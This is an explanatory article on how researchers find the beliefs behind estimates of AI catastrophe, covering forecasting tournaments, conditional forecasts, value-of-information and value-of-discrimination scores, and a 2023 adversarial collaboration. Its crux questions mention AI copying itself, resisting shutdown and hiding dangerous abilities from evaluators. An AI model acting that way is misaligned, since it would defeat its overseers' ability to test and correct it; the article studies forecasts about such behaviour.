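# How researchers identify the beliefs behind people's estimates of AI catastrophe

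## What it means for a belief to drive an estimate of AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe estimate, informally called p(doom) for "probability of doom", is the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, often by the year 2100. Informed people's estimates range from almost zero to almost one. In a small body of work, researchers have tried to find out which other beliefs "drive" these estimates, such as beliefs about how soon powerful AI will arrive or whether its makers will be able to control it. They have asked forecasters for conditional probabilities, split the disaster into steps, run regressions on surveys, sorted respondents into types, read people's written reasons and run experiments. But "drive" has at least four meanings, and a belief can drive an estimate in one sense and not in another.

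### The disagreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on various threats to humanity and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the population below 5,000, by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered these questions.

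From June to October, the participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay out on it, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, despite these months of debate, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

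Forecasting skill does not seem to explain the gap either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared each person's accuracy on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had come due with that person's long-range risk forecasts, and found correlations close to zero. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters thus expected slower progress and also gave lower extinction estimates. The first belief may explain the second, but this pattern alone does not show that it does.

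Public estimates were no closer together in autumn 2026. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, a figure discussed in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, said one in three over ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three*. Hubinger's and Turner's estimates cover a decade, while the tournament's cover most of a century, so the two men differ from the median superforecaster by more than the percentages suggest. Some of the spread may also not reflect any definite belief. The neural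 network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whom Harford also quotes, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

### Four meanings of "drive"

A hypothetical forecaster, Ines, estimates a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. She also thinks it 80% likely that AI will match people at nearly all mental work by 2040. Does her belief about 2040 drive her extinction estimate?

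In one sense, a belief drives an estimate of AI catastrophe if it predicts the estimate across people. Suppose a survey reaches 100 forecasters, including Ines. Of the 50 who expect human-level AI by 2040, 29 give an extinction estimate of 5% or more, compared with only 11 of the 50 who expect it later. Ines is in the first group, so someone who knew only this about her would be right to guess that her estimate is on the high side. In this sense, her belief about 2040 drives her estimate.

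"Drive" can also mean dependence within one person's own conditional probabilities, leaving aside the other 99. Ines puts the chance of extinction at 10.5% if human-level AI arrives by 2040, and at 8% if it arrives later or never. The date makes little difference because she thinks the danger depends on whether developers can check what an AI system is really aiming at before they give it power. Her estimate is 2% if they can and 22% if they can't. In this sense, the belief about checking drives her estimate and the belief about 2040 hardly does.

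Researchers might instead ask Ines to write a paragraph explaining her 10% estimate. She writes about the speed of recent progress and leaves out the difficulty of checking an AI's aims, because nearly everyone she knows takes that difficulty for granted. Her stated reason is the date, even though it has little weight in her own conditional forecasts.

Finally, suppose a colleague convinces her that 2040 is much too early, while nothing else in her situation changes. Her conditional forecast implies that her estimate should now be near 8%, but it drops to 4%, because a sense of urgency had been influencing her whole view of the subject without her noticing. Later, another colleague convinces her that developers will be able to check an AI's aims. She had said this would lower her estimate to 2%, but it barely changes, because she starts to worry that companies under pressure will skip the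 check. If "drive" means that changing the belief would change the estimate, then the belief about 2040 drives it strongly and the belief about checking doesn't, which is the reverse of what her conditional probabilities suggested.

Ines calculated correctly and told the truth. Most readers who hear that a belief drives an estimate take it to mean that changing the belief would change the estimate. That effect is the hardest of the four to observe, since somebody has to change the belief first.

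A belief can explain one person's estimate without explaining why it differs from someone else's. If 95 of the 100 forecasters share Ines's doubts about checking, those doubts may support every high estimate in the sample and still explain almost none of the difference between high and low estimates.

### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. Write U for the ultimate question, the long-range one whose probability needs explaining (here, whether AI causes extinction by 2100), and C for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's probability for U. Then P(U|C) is the probability of U supposing that the answer to C is yes. The law of total probability ties these numbers together:

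P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

For Ines and the year 2040, this gives 0.8 × 10.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 10%, as it should. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on a 2023 follow-up to the tournament, includes an example in which the crux is a reassuring development. A forecaster whose estimate is 25% gives that development a 20% chance. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, and 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

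It follows that the present estimate always lies between the two conditional ones, so nobody can coherently expect to be more worried whichever way a question turns out. In the formula's terms, people may disagree about how likely C is, or they may agree on that and disagree about how likely U is given C.

The tournament offers a real case. After it ended, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, has arisen by 2070, and then to give the probability of human extinction by 2100. Among those who answered, Hadshar reports, the superforecasters' median went from 0.225% without the assumption to 1% with it, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. If slow expected progress were the whole explanation of the superforecasters' low numbers, granting them the AGI should have brought them up to the experts. It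 didn't. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high, and in percentage points the gap grew. A superforecaster who was certain of AGI by 2070 and held these median views would be at 1%, still below what the experts gave with no assumption at all. (The law holds for each person and only loosely for group medians, so this is a rough argument.)

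The wording also changed, from extinction caused by AI in the tournament to human extinction with no cause named in the later survey. The tournament medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds, the same as in the later survey. A respondent who read the new question literally could have given that answer without becoming more worried about AI. So the evidence that arrival dates matter to these forecasters is weaker than the fourfold rise suggests.

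Conditional probabilities also don't show what causes what. If a hundred safety researchers resigned from AI companies next month, Ines might raise her estimate of extinction from 10% to 15%. She would take the resignations as a sign of something the researchers had seen, not as a cause that makes extinction more likely.

### Correlation, confounding and reverse causation

Two things are correlated when they tend to go together across people. The usual measure runs from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect positive one). In the invented survey, the correlation between expecting human-level AI by 2040 and giving an estimate of 5% or more is about 0.37. This correlation could have arisen in at least three ways.

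In the first history the belief about 2040 raises the estimate, and there is nothing more to explain.

In another, a confounder is at work, meaning something that influences both the belief and the estimate. Suppose that 50 of the 100 forecasters belong to a social circle where people talk about AI risk a great deal, and the numbers break down like this:

| | Expect human-level AI by 2040 | Of these, estimate of 5% or more | Expect it later | Of these, estimate of 5% or more |
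|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the circle | 40 | 28 | 10 | 7 |
| Outside the circle | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Everyone | 50 | 29 | 50 | 11 |

Inside the circle, 70% of people give a high estimate, compared with 10% outside it, and neither figure depends on what they think about 2040. The correlation in the bottom row arises only because members of the circle tend to hold both views. A researcher who never asked about membership couldn't tell where the correlation came from.

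The tournament had two possible confounders of this kind. One is involvement in effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage of the full report that a reader quoted beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. LeCun thinks this community accounts for much of the fear. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", referring to effective altruists. The meetup figures are consistent with his view, but equally consistent with people joining because they already found the arguments convincing. A broader candidate is general pessimism. The institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. A belief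 about machine intelligence would not easily explain someone's views on nuclear war, but a sense that civilisation is fragile would explain all three estimates.

In a third history, the estimate comes first and shapes the belief, which is called reverse causation. Forty of the 100 forecasters are already alarmed about AI, perhaps because of a book or a friend. They then read more about AI progress and pick up early dates from what they read, so 29 of the 40 come to expect human-level AI by 2040, compared with 21 of the 60 who aren't alarmed. The people and the bottom row are the same as before, and the correlation is again 0.37.

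In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes how his own conclusion came before his arguments, although it led him away from alarm. He admits that he actively resisted thinking about the subject because he feared moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. In January 2025, his main argument against worrying was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. If a survey had reached him then, he would presumably have given that argument as his reason, and the survey would not have recorded his reluctance. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise suggest that their participants may have continued to disagree as much because of motives, and outlooks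 that people find hard to put into words, as because of explicit arguments.

### What each method can reach

Each method in use bears most directly on one of the four meanings. Drawing a conclusion about another meaning requires an extra assumption, and that assumption is usually what needs testing.

| Method | What it can show directly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts, and scores computed from them | How far the estimate depends on a belief in the person's own probabilities | Whether the person would really move as forecast |
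| Step-by-step probability chains | Dependence again, and the step at which two people part | Whether the person reasoned through the steps or chose figures to suit a total already in mind |
| Correlation and regression | Which beliefs predict the estimate across people | Confounders that nobody measured, and the direction of influence |
| Sorting respondents into worldview types | Which sets of beliefs occur together and predict the estimate | Which belief in the set matters, if any single one does |
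| Analysis of stated reasons | What people name as their reasons | Whether the reason came before the estimate or after it |
| Experiments that try to change a belief | Whether the estimate moves when the researcher intervenes | Whether only the intended belief changed, and whether other people would react alike |

In the invented survey, regression can control for membership of the social circle if the researcher asked about it. Comparing members with members and outsiders with outsiders removes the correlation. Random assignment also works for confounders that nobody recorded, which regression can't control for. If researchers give the persuasive material to people at random, prior alarm and membership of a circle will be spread about evenly over both groups, as long as the groups are large enough.

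When people write down their reasons as a group, readers can learn which arguments were raised, but not which of them, if any, a given member's estimate rested on. The tournament's teams wrote joint summaries of their members' arguments, and Hadshar finds two disputes at the centre of them, over whether advanced enough AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any workable way to kill everyone. Doubters pointed to the logistics and to the millions of people who live in remote places. Others answered with engineered pathogens, nanobots and attacks on supply chains.

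## How conditional forecasts are turned into crux scores

Ines's conditional forecasts show that her estimate depends far more on whether developers can check an AI's aims than on whether human-level AI arrives by 2040. Two beliefs are easy to compare this way, but researchers who put dozens of possible cruxes to a group of forecasters need a common scale. That scale has to reflect how likely an event is as well as how much it would change a forecast, since an event that would change a forecast a lot may have almost no chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute uses two scores. The value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects the answer to a crux to improve their forecast of the ultimate question. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much two people's disagreement is expected to shrink once both know the answer.

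The institute took the name of its first score, value of information, from decision theory. *voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson, 2024) explains that the term refers there to the expected value of getting more information of a particular kind, and that a fact that couldn't change anyone's decision is worth nothing. The institute's score measures how much a forecast is expected to move, and doesn't involve a decision.

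### Value of information

A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 100% scores 0, and anything less scores below 0. VOI is the improvement in log score that a person expects from learning the answer to a crux.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an imaginary forecaster who gives a 20% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Their definition covers extinction and a collapse in which population or world output stays extremely low for a million years. The crux is whether AI will have demonstrably copied itself and avoided shutdown by 2030. The forecaster thinks this is 35% likely, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't.

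Suppose it happens. The new forecast of 28% will score better than the old 20% if the catastrophe comes, and worse if it doesn't. The forecaster now gives those two outcomes probabilities of 28% and 72%, so the expected gain, in base-10 logarithms, is

0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.00797

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new forecast from the old one. For a move from q to p it is

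KL(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when the forecast stays put and positive when it moves in either direction. If the event doesn't happen, the move from 20% to 15.7% gives a smaller divergence, 0.00267. VOI weights each divergence by the chance of the answer that would produce it:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

For this forecaster, that is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

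A crux's raw score means little until it is compared with the maximum, which is the score for learning the answer to U itself. The forecaster gives the catastrophe a 20% chance. Learning that it will happen would improve the log score by log(1/0.20), or 0.699, and learning that it won't would improve it by log(1/0.80), or 0.097. Weighted by their 20% and 80% probabilities, these improvements average 0.217, and the crux's raw score is 2.08% of that. The institute calls this share the percent of maximum (POM). Unlike the raw score, it doesn't depend on the base of the logarithms.

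In information theory, the ceiling is the entropy of U, which measures how uncertain the forecaster is about U. VOI is the mutual information of C and U, the average amount by which learning C reduces that entropy. A single answer can still increase it. A yes moves this forecaster from 20% to 28%, closer to even odds, and raises the entropy from 0.217 to 0.258. A no lowers it to 0.189. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.213, which before rounding is lower than the original entropy by the same 0.0045. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), another of the institute's studies, mistakenly equates the divergence for a yes answer with the fall in entropy from that answer. The two are equal only when averaged over both answers.

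Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic score because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. With the logarithm alone, however, the change from 15% to 18% still scores higher. Its divergence is 0.0015, almost nine times that of the change from 0.1% to 0.2%. Dividing by the maximum reverses the order, giving 0.8% for the change from 15% to 18% and 4.9% for the change from 0.1% to 0.2%.

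For Ines, the question about checking an AI's aims scores 17% of the maximum and the question about 2040 scores 0.2%. But when her colleagues changed her mind, the 2040 question affected her estimate more. VOI is calculated from people's predictions of their own reactions, so it is wrong when those predictions are wrong.

### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to each of two people and still leave them as far apart as before. VOD therefore starts from a measure of how far apart they are now. Say that Alice's estimate is a and Bob's is b. If Bob is right, Alice would improve her expected log score by KL(b‖a) if she adopted his forecast. If Alice is right, Bob would improve his by KL(a‖b) if he adopted hers. The institute adds the two together, and the sum simplifies to

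D = (a − b) × (log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b)))

which is the gap between their probabilities times the gap between their log odds.

In an invented example from the report by Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice expects AGI and Bob doesn't. The formula gives the values in the last column.

| | Alice | Bob | Disagreement (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI | 99% | 1% | |
| AI catastrophe estimate now | 60% | 1% | 1.28 |
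| Estimate if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 60% | 0.4% | 1.53 |

To average the last two rows, the institute needs a single probability of AGI, so it pools Alice's and Bob's probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. Alice's odds are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the product is 1, its square root is 1, and the pooled probability is 50%. The expected disagreement is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.53, or about 0.77. VOD is the present disagreement minus the expected one, which is about 0.52 using unrounded figures, or 40% of the present disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux and one with a negative VOD a divergent crux.

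The 40% is a share of D, not of the gap in percentage points, which would shrink by about half, from 59 points to an expected 30. A question can also have a high VOD when its VOI is zero. Alice's estimate is 60% whether or not AGI arrives, so the question has a VOI of zero for her, even though the answer would do much to settle her dispute with Bob.

Pooling is the weakest step because neither Alice nor Bob believes that AGI has a 50% chance. If the calculation used Alice's probability alone, 99% of the disagreement would disappear. If it used Bob's alone, the disagreement would grow by 18%, because he expects AGI not to arrive and his own estimate to fall a little further below hers. The score of 0.52 is what someone halfway between them would expect, and Alice and Bob would disagree about whether it should be positive.

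### The answer that nobody gave

For each crux in the 2023 follow-up to the tournament, participants stated P(U), P(C) and P(U|C). The researchers did not ask for P(U|not C). They imputed it, that is, they worked it out from the other three by rearranging the law of total probability:

P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / P(not C)

For the forecaster at 20%, this gives (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's public data set, *adversarial-collab*, has columns only for the three stated probabilities.

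When an event is unlikely, the imputed figure for P(U|not C) stays close to P(U), so the method does little harm. But when an event is likely, a small error in P(U|C) produces a larger error in the imputed figure. For example, suppose someone puts P(U) at 20% and thinks an event is 80% likely. If they write 22% for P(U|C), the formula gives 12% for P(U|not C), and the crux scores 1.1% of the maximum. If they write 24%, the formula gives 4% and the score is 5.2%. A difference of two percentage points in a rough guess makes the score almost five times as high by changing a number that the person never considered.

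A person's forecasts can contradict one another. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 10% chance that a colleague's meeting will end by 5:30 and a 50% chance that she will leave work on time if it does. Her overall chance of leaving on time must then be at least 5%, so that person can't also put it at 1%. The researchers asked participants to revise answers of this kind. Of 647 sets of forecasts, they dropped six that remained impossible and seven more that implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100% if the event didn't happen. They excluded only 2% of the sets, but the check catches only gross contradictions, and someone answering at random would sometimes pass it.

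McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent conditional forecasts, that staff at the Forecasting Research Institute also find them hard, and that nobody knows how accurate people are at making them. Asking forecasters for the fourth probability, P(U|not C), as well as imputing it would be a partial test. The institute's *voivod* software, which computes the scores, already has a separate function for respondents who state all four probabilities. If someone's stated P(U|not C) were far from the imputed one, the score would not be measuring a settled set of conditional beliefs.

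*Improving judgments of existential risk* suggests another way to check how informative a question is, which is to reward top forecasters for predicting how informative the others judge it to be. That would give forecasters a reason to think carefully, but it would test whether they understand each other rather than whether anyone's estimate would change.

### Low estimates and unlikely events

Someone with a very low estimate can't coherently expect to become much more worried. Since P(C) × P(U|C) can't exceed P(U), a person whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise it to 1%. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a man whose estimate is one in a million. He can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that would raise it to 0.1%. This limit partly explains why skeptics expect to learn little from the next few years,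 so that expectation needn't mean they are closed-minded.

A person's starting estimate also limits the VOI a crux can have for them. The maximum is 0.244 for a person at 25% and 0.0034 for a person at 0.1%. POM corrects for this by expressing VOI as a percentage of that maximum, but hides how little the person at 0.1% moves. For Rosenberg and colleagues' forecaster at 25%, the reassuring development that would lower the estimate to 6.2% scores about 5%. The same report describes a skeptic at 1% who gives a crux a 20% chance and would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. That crux scores about 9.5%, although the skeptic's estimate would stay below the other forecaster's however either crux resolved.

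Improbable events score low even if they would be very alarming. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1%, gives some event a one in 10,000 chance, and would raise the estimate to 50% if the event occurred. That event scores 0.3% of the maximum. A question with even odds that would move the same forecaster to 1.5% or 0.5%, depending on the answer, scores 2.4%, eight times as much. Rosenberg and colleagues list alarming events separately as "red flags", regardless of their probability, and note that people often mean these when they talk about cruxes for AI risk.

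This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to explain an estimate. The forecaster at 1% is nearly certain that the event won't happen, and that certainty may be what keeps the estimate low. If a colleague persuaded them that the event had a 20% chance, and nothing else changed, their own conditional forecasts would put the estimate at about 11%. VOI measures what a person still expects to learn, so it gives almost no weight to their firmest beliefs. Two people could disagree about AI catastrophe only because one gives this event a 20% chance and the other gives it one in 10,000, and the second person's VOI would not show this.

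### Different events under one question

A forecasting question can resolve yes in many ways, and people condition on the ones they find likely. Rosenberg and colleagues discuss a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that holds out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture an incident that only technically meets the question's wording. They then give different values of P(U|C) because they have different events in mind, though they appear to disagree about what the same event would mean.

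Two participants in the 2023 study, under the aliases Vincent and Stella, drew opposite conclusions from the same question, which asked whether world output in some year up to 2070 would exceed its previous record by more than 15%. Both belonged to the concerned group. Vincent thought such growth 35% likely and put the chance of existential catastrophe at 60% if it occurred and 13.9% if it didn't, reasoning that economically useful AI and AI that could end the world probably have a lot in common. Stella thought it 52% likely and put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if it occurred and 19.8% if it didn't. She had noticed that the question's rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she took a yes to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

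Under this formula, Vincent's answers score 19% of his maximum and Stella's score 18% of hers. They react in opposite ways, but their scores are almost the same because KL divergence is positive whether a probability rises or falls. A yes would widen the gap between their forecasts from about 20 percentage points to 59. Anyone who saw only the VOI figures might conclude that the two share a crux.

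A score of zero can be just as ambiguous. In the public data, a participant under the alias Eve gives an estimate of 3% and keeps it at 3% if deadly AI-assisted cyberattacks occur, so her VOI is zero. The three recorded numbers would be the same whether she thinks the attacks are irrelevant or thinks the danger they reveal would be offset by the useful response they provoke.

### Signal and cause

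The prompt in the 2023 study asked participants for their probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this can be read in two ways. Respondents who read it causally imagine that the event happens while everything else stays the same, and estimate what difference it would make. Respondents who read it evidentially imagine learning that the event has happened, and take into account what else that would tell them about the world. The researchers judge from the written rationales that most participants read it evidentially. They conclude that they can't say much about whether participants thought the events themselves would be good or bad. McCaslin and colleagues likewise did not ask their interviewees whether the links between events were causal.

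The two readings can imply opposite changes in the estimated risk. Rosenberg and colleagues mention AI regulation, which might reduce the risk but might also pass only because AI had become alarming. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI systems will appear by 2030, and expects regulation to follow mostly if they do.

| | Chance of this case | Chance that regulation passes | Catastrophe with regulation | Catastrophe without it |
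|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems appear | 20% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| They don't appear | 80% | 20% | 1% | 2% |

Regulation lowers the risk in both rows. Yet on the evidential reading, the forecaster's probability of catastrophe is 15.5% if regulation passes and 4.8% if it doesn't, because dangerous systems have appeared in half of the cases where it passes and in only 6% of the cases where it fails. If governments instead decided by tossing a coin, so that a new law was not evidence of danger, the forecaster would put the probability of catastrophe at 6.8% with regulation and 11.6% without it. Statisticians write these causal probabilities as P(U|do(C)) and P(U|do(not C)) to distinguish them from P(U|C) and P(U|not C).

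VOI uses only the evidential pair. In this example, regulation scores 5.3% of the maximum, more than twice the score of the crux about self-copying AI. This doesn't show that regulation would help, or that the forecaster believes it would. Rearranging the formula wouldn't fix this, because mutual information is symmetric. Learning C is exactly as informative about U as learning U would be about C, so the score would be the same if U caused C instead of C causing U.

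A symptom can still be a good predictor of someone's reactions. If the forecaster would go from 8.2% to 15.5% on hearing that regulation had passed, then the score of 5.3% is a fair measure of how much that news matters to their forecast. But it would be a mistake to treat regulation as the reason for the estimate, which rests on the forecaster's belief about dangerous systems. A question about those systems would score 30% of the maximum, but "dangerous" is hard to define in a way that a judge could confirm by 2030, whereas anyone can check whether a law has passed. Some of the higher-scoring questions in the 2023 study were about whether respected colleagues would change their own estimates, which is almost purely a symptom.

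## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between 22 forecasters

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with 11 people who gave high estimates of AI catastrophe and 11 who gave low ones. Their job was to find cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. As far as Rosenberg and colleagues know, nobody had applied scores like VOI and VOD to questions about AI before.

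Their report came out in 2024. In December 2025 the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed article on the same study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025). Its title is more modest, replacing "roots of disagreement" with "belief updating" and "the limits of adversarial collaboration". The article is 17 pages long and has a slightly different list of authors. The 2024 report runs to more than 100 pages and contains the question wordings, the individual forecasts and the reliability checks.

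### Recruitment and procedure

For the skeptical group, the institute chose people who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, it looked for people likely to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, recommended the first candidates. The institute then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. At the start, estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 ranged from 4% to 65% in the concerned group and from almost zero to 3% in the skeptical group.

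The study chose participants for their estimates, which makes the causes of those estimates harder to identify. The two groups also differed in profession and social circle, and either difference could explain both a group's beliefs and its estimates. The study left out people with middling views, which tends to make correlations across the 22 forecasters stronger than they would be in an ordinary sample.

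The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls, and the rest of the debate took place on a private forum. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

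Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the staff turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. Four further questions were worded more carefully, and participants spent about an hour on each. Three of the four were new versions of ten-minute questions, so their answers provide a rough check on the quicker ones.

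In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's case well, and they take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the source of the disagreement. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that the skeptics had left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that survival requires many things to go right.

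### Changes over the eight weeks

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, one of them from 60% to 30%, and none raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error.

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But GPT-4 had just come out, governments were starting to respond to AI, and some participants attributed the change to those events rather than the debate. The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news without taking part, so researchers can't separate the effect of the debate from that of the news.

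The gap narrowed but did not close when the institute used a less extreme definition of disaster. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the skeptics gave 1%. The two groups therefore disagree about much more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### High-scoring and low-scoring questions

The table gives group medians for eight of the questions due by 2030. "Share of maximum" is the percent of maximum (POM) for VOI. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

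| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: estimate if yes / if no | Concerned: share of maximum | Skeptical: chance of yes | Skeptical: estimate if yes / if no | Skeptical: share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.00% |
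| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate on its own | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.35% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster's extinction estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.45% |
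| AI sways an election without human direction | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.09% | 0.3% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.03% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 0% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% |

The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment and the people who work on it, while the skeptics' were about lethal technology, power-seeking AI systems, and the opinions of superforecasters. The two groups had none of their five best questions in common, so settling what one group is unsure about would often do little to persuade the other.

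Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups. One was the question about US growth. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and many thought 4% growth was too ordinary to be informative. Another question was about a US law requiring tests of AI systems before release, a third was about AI-written academic articles and popular apps, and a fourth was about a partisan split over AI. The last two were about different forms of evidence for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down.

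Some zeros may reflect a question's wording more than its subject. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but the question required only four peer-reviewed examples of it, and a concerned participant with the alias Ume thought these would be easy to produce. Other zeros, possibly including Eve's, may be the result of opposing effects that cancelled out. One participant noted that large growth gains from AI could be good news about control or bad news about capabilities.

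Individuals' best questions scored higher than the group medians suggest. The median concerned participant's best question scored 5.3% of the maximum, and the median skeptic's scored 9.5%. These figures are probably too high, because each participant's best score is the largest of up to 37, based mostly on ten-minute guesses, and any random error in the scores will usually have pushed the largest one upwards.

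### The best convergent crux

The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade being switched off outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. One of the question's two versions was the best convergent crux due by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up was best for seven pairs.

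Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the pair that had the middle score. Blake, a skeptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, thought a positive finding was 15% likely and would barely change that risk estimate in response. Yael, who put the risk at 22.9%, thought a positive finding was 31.5% likely and would raise the estimate to 30.5% if it occurred and lower it to 19.4% if it did not. Pooling their probabilities gives a 22.2% chance of a positive finding, and the VOD is 5.35% of their current disagreement.

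The report equates this with 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between them. That figure seems to be 5.35% of the gap in points, but the percentage applies to the logarithmic measure of disagreement. Calculated directly, the gap would be 30.3 points after a positive finding and 19.2 otherwise. Weighted by the pooled probability of a positive finding, the average is 21.7 points, so the expected narrowing is about 1.0 point, or 4.6%.

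Although this is a convergent crux, a positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart. They would converge only if there were no such finding by 2030 and Yael became less worried. Expecting them to converge also depends on Blake's view of the odds of a positive finding. Yael can't coherently expect her own estimate to fall on average, so using her 31.5% instead of the pooled figure almost eliminates the expected narrowing.

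The group medians also don't show that the concerned forecasters disagreed about how a positive finding would change their estimates. Five of them would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, but Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, mainly because Ume thinks an AI with these abilities would probably reveal them to testers only if it were already safe.

### Is the gap in the chances or the conditionals?

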